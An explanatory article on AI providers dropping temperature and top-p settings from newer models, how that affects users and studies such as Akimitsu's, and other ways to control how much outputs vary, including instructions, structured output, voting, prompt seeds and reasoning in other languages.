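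### Which models still accept a temperature

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries still define these settings, so a program that uses them can pass its automatic checks and then fail when it sends the request. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also leave out all three settings on its newest models.

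OpenAI ties the settings to reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove temperature and top-p unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so they never accept the settings. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google ignores the settings on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says later generations will return an error if a user sets them. Gemini 4 Argon, whose release Google (2026) dates to October 13, is a later generation, so it should return an error if a user sets a custom temperature.

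DeepSeek's own service ignores the settings on its reasoning model R1 without raising an error, as Akimitsu reports in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). But R1's weights are public, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can still set the temperature.

| Model | What happens to a custom temperature or top-p |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic returns an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic says to leave it out, and some values return an error |
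| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI does not support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | It works only at a reasoning effort of "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google ignores it |
| DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's service | DeepSeek ignores it |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | The user's software applies it |

The defaults matter more when users can't change them. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64. Suppose a model interprets "What is the capital of Georgia?" as a question about the country 96% of the time and about the US state 4% of the time, and a single token decides the answer. Without truncation, there would be a 56% chance of at least one "Atlanta" in 20 runs. With top-p fixed at 0.95, "Tbilisi" alone reaches the threshold, so "Atlanta" never appears.

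### What reasons did the companies give?

Google took an earlier, milder step in November 2025, when its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 because Google had optimised the model's reasoning for that value. The guide warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex maths and reasoning tasks. Google repeats the warning in its prompting advice for cloud customers, but gives no measurements in either place.

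The warning is plausible, because the compressed version of Qwen3-32B described earlier looped more often with greedy decoding than at a temperature of 0.6. But looping at low temperatures doesn't explain why Google also ignores values above 1.0.

Google's notice about Gemini 3.6 Flash gives no reason for removing the settings, and neither do the Anthropic and OpenAI guides. One possible explanation is that training with rewards uses answers sampled at fixed settings, so a model may learn to work well only near those settings.

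### What do users object to?

A post on Google's developer forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, gathers many of the objections. It describes companies that run customer-service bots at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.3, and marketers who write versions of an advert at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and test which one sells. Its author also argues that researchers can't properly reproduce a study if the provider hides and fixes the sampling settings, and asks for three to six months' notice of such changes and full control for paying developers whose identity Google has verified. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer complains that Anthropic gave no transition period either, and asks how to replace a temperature of 0.

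Some of these objections overstate what users lost. The forum poster treats a temperature of 0 as a guarantee of reproducible output, but output can still vary on an ordinary server. The marketers would see little difference between their three versions if their model hardly responds to temperature. A comparison table in the post also lists Claude Opus 4.8 as accepting every setting, although Anthropic had already removed them.

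The objection about research is stronger, because a researcher who reports a temperature needs to know that the model used it, while a user who wants one good answer may not care which sampler produced it.

### Experiments with a temperature that does nothing

Akimitsu tested how irrelevant information affects language models. He gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a distracting passage, and with and without a request to explain the answer. He planned to collect five answers from each model to each of the four versions of a problem, or 45,600 answers in total. He sent every request with a temperature of 0, so that differences between the five answers would come from the model and its server, not from deliberate sampling.

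Temperature had no effect on some of the models. Akimitsu used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenAI would reject a temperature sent directly to its reasoning models, but OpenRouter removed the setting without reporting it. When he sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5, he got a normal answer and no error. He also sent DeepSeek R1 the same prompt twice at a temperature of 0. Both answers were correct, but the working differed, and the amount of reasoning varied by about 13%.

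Akimitsu reports that four OpenAI models and DeepSeek R1 ignored the temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 probably did as well. He counts Claude models that answer without a reasoning stage among those that apply the temperature, but Anthropic rejects a temperature of 0 on Opus 4.7. OpenRouter may have hidden this error too, since it states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it will ignore the settings for Claude Sonnet 5.

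This doesn't undermine the study's main result, that the distracting passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, because Akimitsu compared each model with itself. Whatever a model's actual temperature was, it was the same with and without the passage.

His comparison of consistency across model types is less well supported. He scored consistency as (5 − a) / 5, where a is the number of times the answer changed over five runs. The passage lowered the score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. He concludes that models without reasoning repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models change their answers between runs.

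The sampler could cause part of that difference. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the passage lowers the probability of the more likely one from 90% to 70%. If a model samples at T = 1 and is scored on how consistent its answers are across runs, its average score falls from 0.86 to 0.66. A model that actually uses greedy decoding gives the more likely answer every time, so it scores 1 in both cases. According to Akimitsu, all five models with no reasoning mode applied the temperature of 0, but at least two of the 17 that reason by default did not.

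An experiment that compares temperatures of 0 and 1 on a model that ignores the setting is comparing the default with itself, so it will find no effect.

A researcher can check whether the temperature setting still works by sending the same request for a paragraph of open-ended text thirty times at each of two temperatures. In Nicholson's tests, gpt-4o-mini wrote about seven different texts in thirty runs at temperature 0 and about thirty at 0.7. If the number of different texts is high and about the same at both settings, the temperature probably isn't reaching the sampler. A short question is a poor test, because many chat models give the same short answer at any ordinary temperature. Sending requests directly to the company that makes the model also helps, because the researcher can then see its error messages.

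### Getting the same answer more often

Anthropic and Google recommend better prompts as a substitute for the settings. Google advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules for their task in the system instruction, which applies to a whole conversation.

An instruction changes the probabilities themselves, so it can merge synonyms, which temperature can't do. In the shop example, suppose the user asks the model to write "closed" for any shop that isn't trading. If the model always complies, the probability of "shut" moves to "closed", and two runs give the same word 59% of the time at T = 1, compared with 34% before. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave almost the same agreement, 58%, but did so by making "empty" and "open" rarer, whereas the instruction leaves their probabilities unchanged.

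Precise instructions can probably help a good deal, since clear descriptions gave much more consistent programs than vague ones in Richter and Papadakis's tests. But the instructions have to narrow the answer. When Akimitsu added "Provide a complete explanation." to half of his prompts, accuracy rose by about six percentage points, while the consistency score rose by only 0.009, which could easily be chance.

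Google gives advice on prompt wording, again without measurements. A broad ban such as "Do not infer" can stop a model from doing basic arithmetic, so Google suggests telling the model to calculate and reason only from the supplied text. In a long prompt, a model may fail to follow limits on length or format that come too early, so Google recommends putting them last.

Structured output is a stricter way to control the form of an answer. The developer supplies a template, such as a field that can hold only "yes" or "no", and the service returns text that fits it. It usually does this by removing every token that would break the template before the model picks the next one. In the earlier example, five replies about Sunday opening had identical text in 10% of pairs and the same final answer in 60%. With a yes-or-no field, 60% of pairs would have identical text because the wording could no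 longer vary, but the one reply that the shop is open would remain.

Structured output matters more now because Anthropic and Google have also withdrawn prefilling, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's answer. Developers used prefilling to force a format, and it could also settle an early choice that the rest of the answer depended on. Both companies suggest structured output as a replacement. Anthropic doesn't offer it on Claude Fable 5.2 to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, and tells them to check the format with their own code instead.

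Majority voting can make the content more stable too. If the model answers that the shop is closed in 80% of runs, two single runs agree 68% of the time. Two users who each take the majority of five runs agree 89% of the time, at five times the cost. Voting helps much less when the answers are more evenly split. If the most common answer appears in only 60% of runs, taking the majority of five raises agreement only from 52% to 57%.

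Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. On the problems where Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the distracting passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the consistency score only fell from 0.878 to 0.869. In many of those cases, a user who took a vote over five runs would have received the same wrong answer by a clear majority.

A user who needs exactly the same text every time can save the first answer and reuse it whenever an identical prompt comes up. This works with any provider. Another option is to use a model that still accepts the settings, such as GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning effort at "none", but giving up reasoning may reduce accuracy on hard problems. Without the distracting passage, the models in Akimitsu's study that reason by default answered 67% correctly, compared with 44% for those with no reasoning mode. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may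 not explain the whole gap.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

To get more variety, a user can ask for several answers in one response, each with an estimated probability, and have a program pick one at random using those probabilities. Suppose a model outputs 17 almost every time someone asks for a random number from 1 to 30. If the user asks for five numbers and their probabilities instead, the model might return 17, 4, 23, 8 and 11 at 20% each. The program would then pick 17 only about one time in five, because the random draw happens outside the model.

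Similar methods have given encouraging results. In Saparina and Lapata's tests, listing the possible readings in one response worked better than drawing ten separate samples. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time, and most of the rarer ones came from answers that listed several metaphors.

The model writes the probabilities in such a list as text, and they may differ from the probabilities its sampler uses. Users can't compare the two when a GPT-6 model reasons, because OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities in that case. A mismatch would be a serious problem for someone simulating a survey, where the result depends on getting the proportions right, but would matter little to someone who wants story ideas and would be happy with any of the five.

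### Putting a random seed in the prompt

Users can also generate a random number and include it in the prompt. Unlike the seed that controls a sampler's random draws, this number is text that the model reads. For example, a user might ask the model to divide the number by 50, add 1 to the remainder, and name the US state in that position in alphabetical order. For 83,417, the remainder is 17, so the answer is the eighteenth state, Louisiana. If the model counts correctly, random numbers make all fifty states almost exactly equally likely, which no temperature achieved in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests. A small program could choose the state more reliably, and the user could then ask the model for a story set there.

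Randomness in a prompt helps only if it affects something the answer depends on. Hou and Tang shuffled the facts and options in logic puzzles, which helped because it changed where the models began their search. Wang and colleagues added lines from a nonsense poem to programming prompts, which didn't help.

### Reasoning in other languages

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) made models reason in different languages before answering in English. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and the model usually continued in that language. After the reasoning, they inserted an English sentence so that the model would answer in English.

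One study tested three sizes of Qwen3 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 open-ended questions, with fifteen answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. Another model grouped equivalent answers. Qwen3-8B's fifteen answers fell into 4.3 groups on average when it reasoned in English, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language for each answer. For Qwen3-32B, the number rose from 5.3 to 7.0. On Qwen3-8B, mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as English reasoning at 2.0.

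Answer quality usually fell only slightly. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers out of 100, and reasoning in a language other than English lowered the average by 1 to 2 points, depending on the model. The DeepSeek model's score fell further in some languages. Tagalog gave it the most distinct answers of any single language but lowered its score from 96 to 91.

In another experiment, Xu and Zhang compared the method with simpler ones on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. They used DeepSeek-8B, a smaller model than the one in the first experiment. They again took fifteen answers per question and measured the spread with entropy, scaled to a maximum of 100.

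| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning, T = 0.6 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 52 |
| English reasoning, T = 1.0 | 39 | 33 | 44 | 60 |
| Asking for novel answers | 53 | 38 | 53 | 55 |
| Question in fifteen languages | 52 | 45 | 46 | 67 |
| Reasoning in fifteen languages | 59 | 48 | 50 | 73 |

Raising the temperature to 1.0 did little to spread out the Qwen models' answers, and asking for novel answers did more. Mixing the reasoning languages gave the widest spread on three of the four models, but asking for novel answers spread them more on Qwen3-32B. The scores measure only how spread out the answers were. Xu and Zhang didn't check whether the answers came closer to those of real people, and an even spread would be wrong for a question on which most people agree.

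Users of the models that dropped the temperature setting can't copy this method directly, because it requires inserting text into the model's reasoning, and Anthropic and Google now reject even a prefilled answer. It works on open-weight models, but their users can still change the temperature. Translating the question needs no special access, and in the survey test it added 58% to 80% as much spread as mixing the reasoning languages did.
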